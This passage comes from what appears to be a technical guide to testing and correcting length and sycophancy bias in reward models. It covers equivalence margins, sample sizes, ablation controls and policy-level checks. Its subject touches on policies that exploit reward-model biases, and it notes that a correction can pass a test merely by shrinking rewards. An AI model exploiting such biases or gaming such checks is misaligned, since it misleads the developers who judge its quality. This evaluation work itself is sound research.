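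The margin should depend on what the reward is used for. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend choosing the smallest effect that would matter in practice and justifying the choice openly. They mention that two drugs count as bioequivalent when the interval for the ratio between them lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The same range could be applied to a policy. If a long and a short answer are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and β is 0.1, a leftover length effect of 0.10 points makes the best policy produce the long answer e^1, or about 2.7, times as often as the short one. Keeping that ratio below 1.25 requires a margin of β · ln 1.25, or about 0.022 points.

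Testing against a narrow margin takes many pairs. If the differences in reward have a standard deviation of 1 point and the true remaining effect is zero, Lakens's formula gives about 860 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of passing at a margin of 0.10. At a margin of 0.022, it gives about 17,000. That many would be impractical with human judges, but it is feasible when a language model edits the answers and a reward model scores them.

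A correction can also pass the test by compressing the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten would reduce an effect of 0.50 to 0.05 without removing any bias. The developer should report the spread of the rewards before and after the correction, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, and rescale the corrected rewards before applying the margin.

### Measuring again

The data used to build a correction can't show that it works elsewhere. A new measurement needs prompts and editors that played no part in choosing the component or the strength of the correction. It also needs a positive control, an effect that the measurement should detect. To test an ablation, the developer has to train a bias into a copy of the reward model as the control, because a bonus added to the final score isn't carried by any component inside the network.

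A new difference-of-means probe at the last hidden state gives no information beyond the new scores, because the average score shift on the new pairs equals w′·(μ₊ − μ₋), where w′ is the corrected set of weights. The probe is more useful after an ablation in an earlier layer, because it can show whether later layers have recovered the feature from another copy. Finding the feature there is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the correction failed, since a reward model still has to detect length when a user asks for fifty words. The correction fails if the feature moves the score again.

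Testing many features makes false alarms more likely. If 20 features have no effect and the threshold is 5 per cent, independent tests will produce at least one false alarm 64 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25 per cent in this example. This suits a search for biases but is a poor choice for checking side effects, because a stricter threshold makes harm harder to detect.

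A developer who uses equivalence tests to claim that ten off-target features all stayed within their margins needs no Bonferroni correction, because the claim requires every test to pass. But even when no feature has changed, ten independent tests that each have an 80 per cent chance of passing will all pass only 11 per cent of the time, so the tests need larger samples.

### Testing the policy

The last test is to optimise a policy against the corrected reward model, because fixed responses can't show what a policy will do. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. They also recommend using at least two reference policies of different lineages, such as models from two families, because the same correction can help one policy and harm another.

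The main comparison is between policies optimised on the debiased reward and policies optimised on the original reward, with β tuned separately for each. It is also useful to train a control policy after a random ablation of equal size. If the control improves as much as the debiased policy, removing the bias was not the reason for the improvement. This control is worth including because Shinoda and colleagues found gains with FsfairX without any reduction in length bias.

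Tests should show that quality rises and that each off-target feature stays within its own margin. With reinforcement learning, the sample size for both claims is the number of training runs, because the thousands of answers from one run are not independent. With four runs on each reward, the 90 per cent interval for a difference extends about 1.4 between-run standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If stated confidence has a between-run standard deviation of 0.02, four runs on each reward cannot establish that it drifted by less than 0.02. Best-of-N selection takes less compute to repeat, but rescaling the reward doesn't change which answer it selects.

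### What can a developer conclude from some of the tests?

Ablation, insertion and fresh probes require access to the reward model's weights and activations. The other tests require only its scores, although reinforcement learning also requires a policy that the developer can train. Someone who can only query a reward model can therefore establish that it has a bias, subtract a length penalty from its scores, and test whether the penalty works.

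The effect and standard tests are enough for a developer to say that the reward model has a length bias on the prompts tested, and to warn others about it. If ablation and insertion also succeed, the developer can say that a particular component carries the bias, but deleting that component could still damage the reward. If the correction also passes the content and repetition tests, it is reasonable to use the corrected reward to rank answers like those tested, but the result of training a policy on it is still uncertain.

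A developer can also skip the component tests and go straight to testing the policy. If a length penalty passes all the other tests, the developer may call it a working remedy for the policies tested. If it passes only the policy test, the developer has a better policy but no evidence that the bias made the old one worse.
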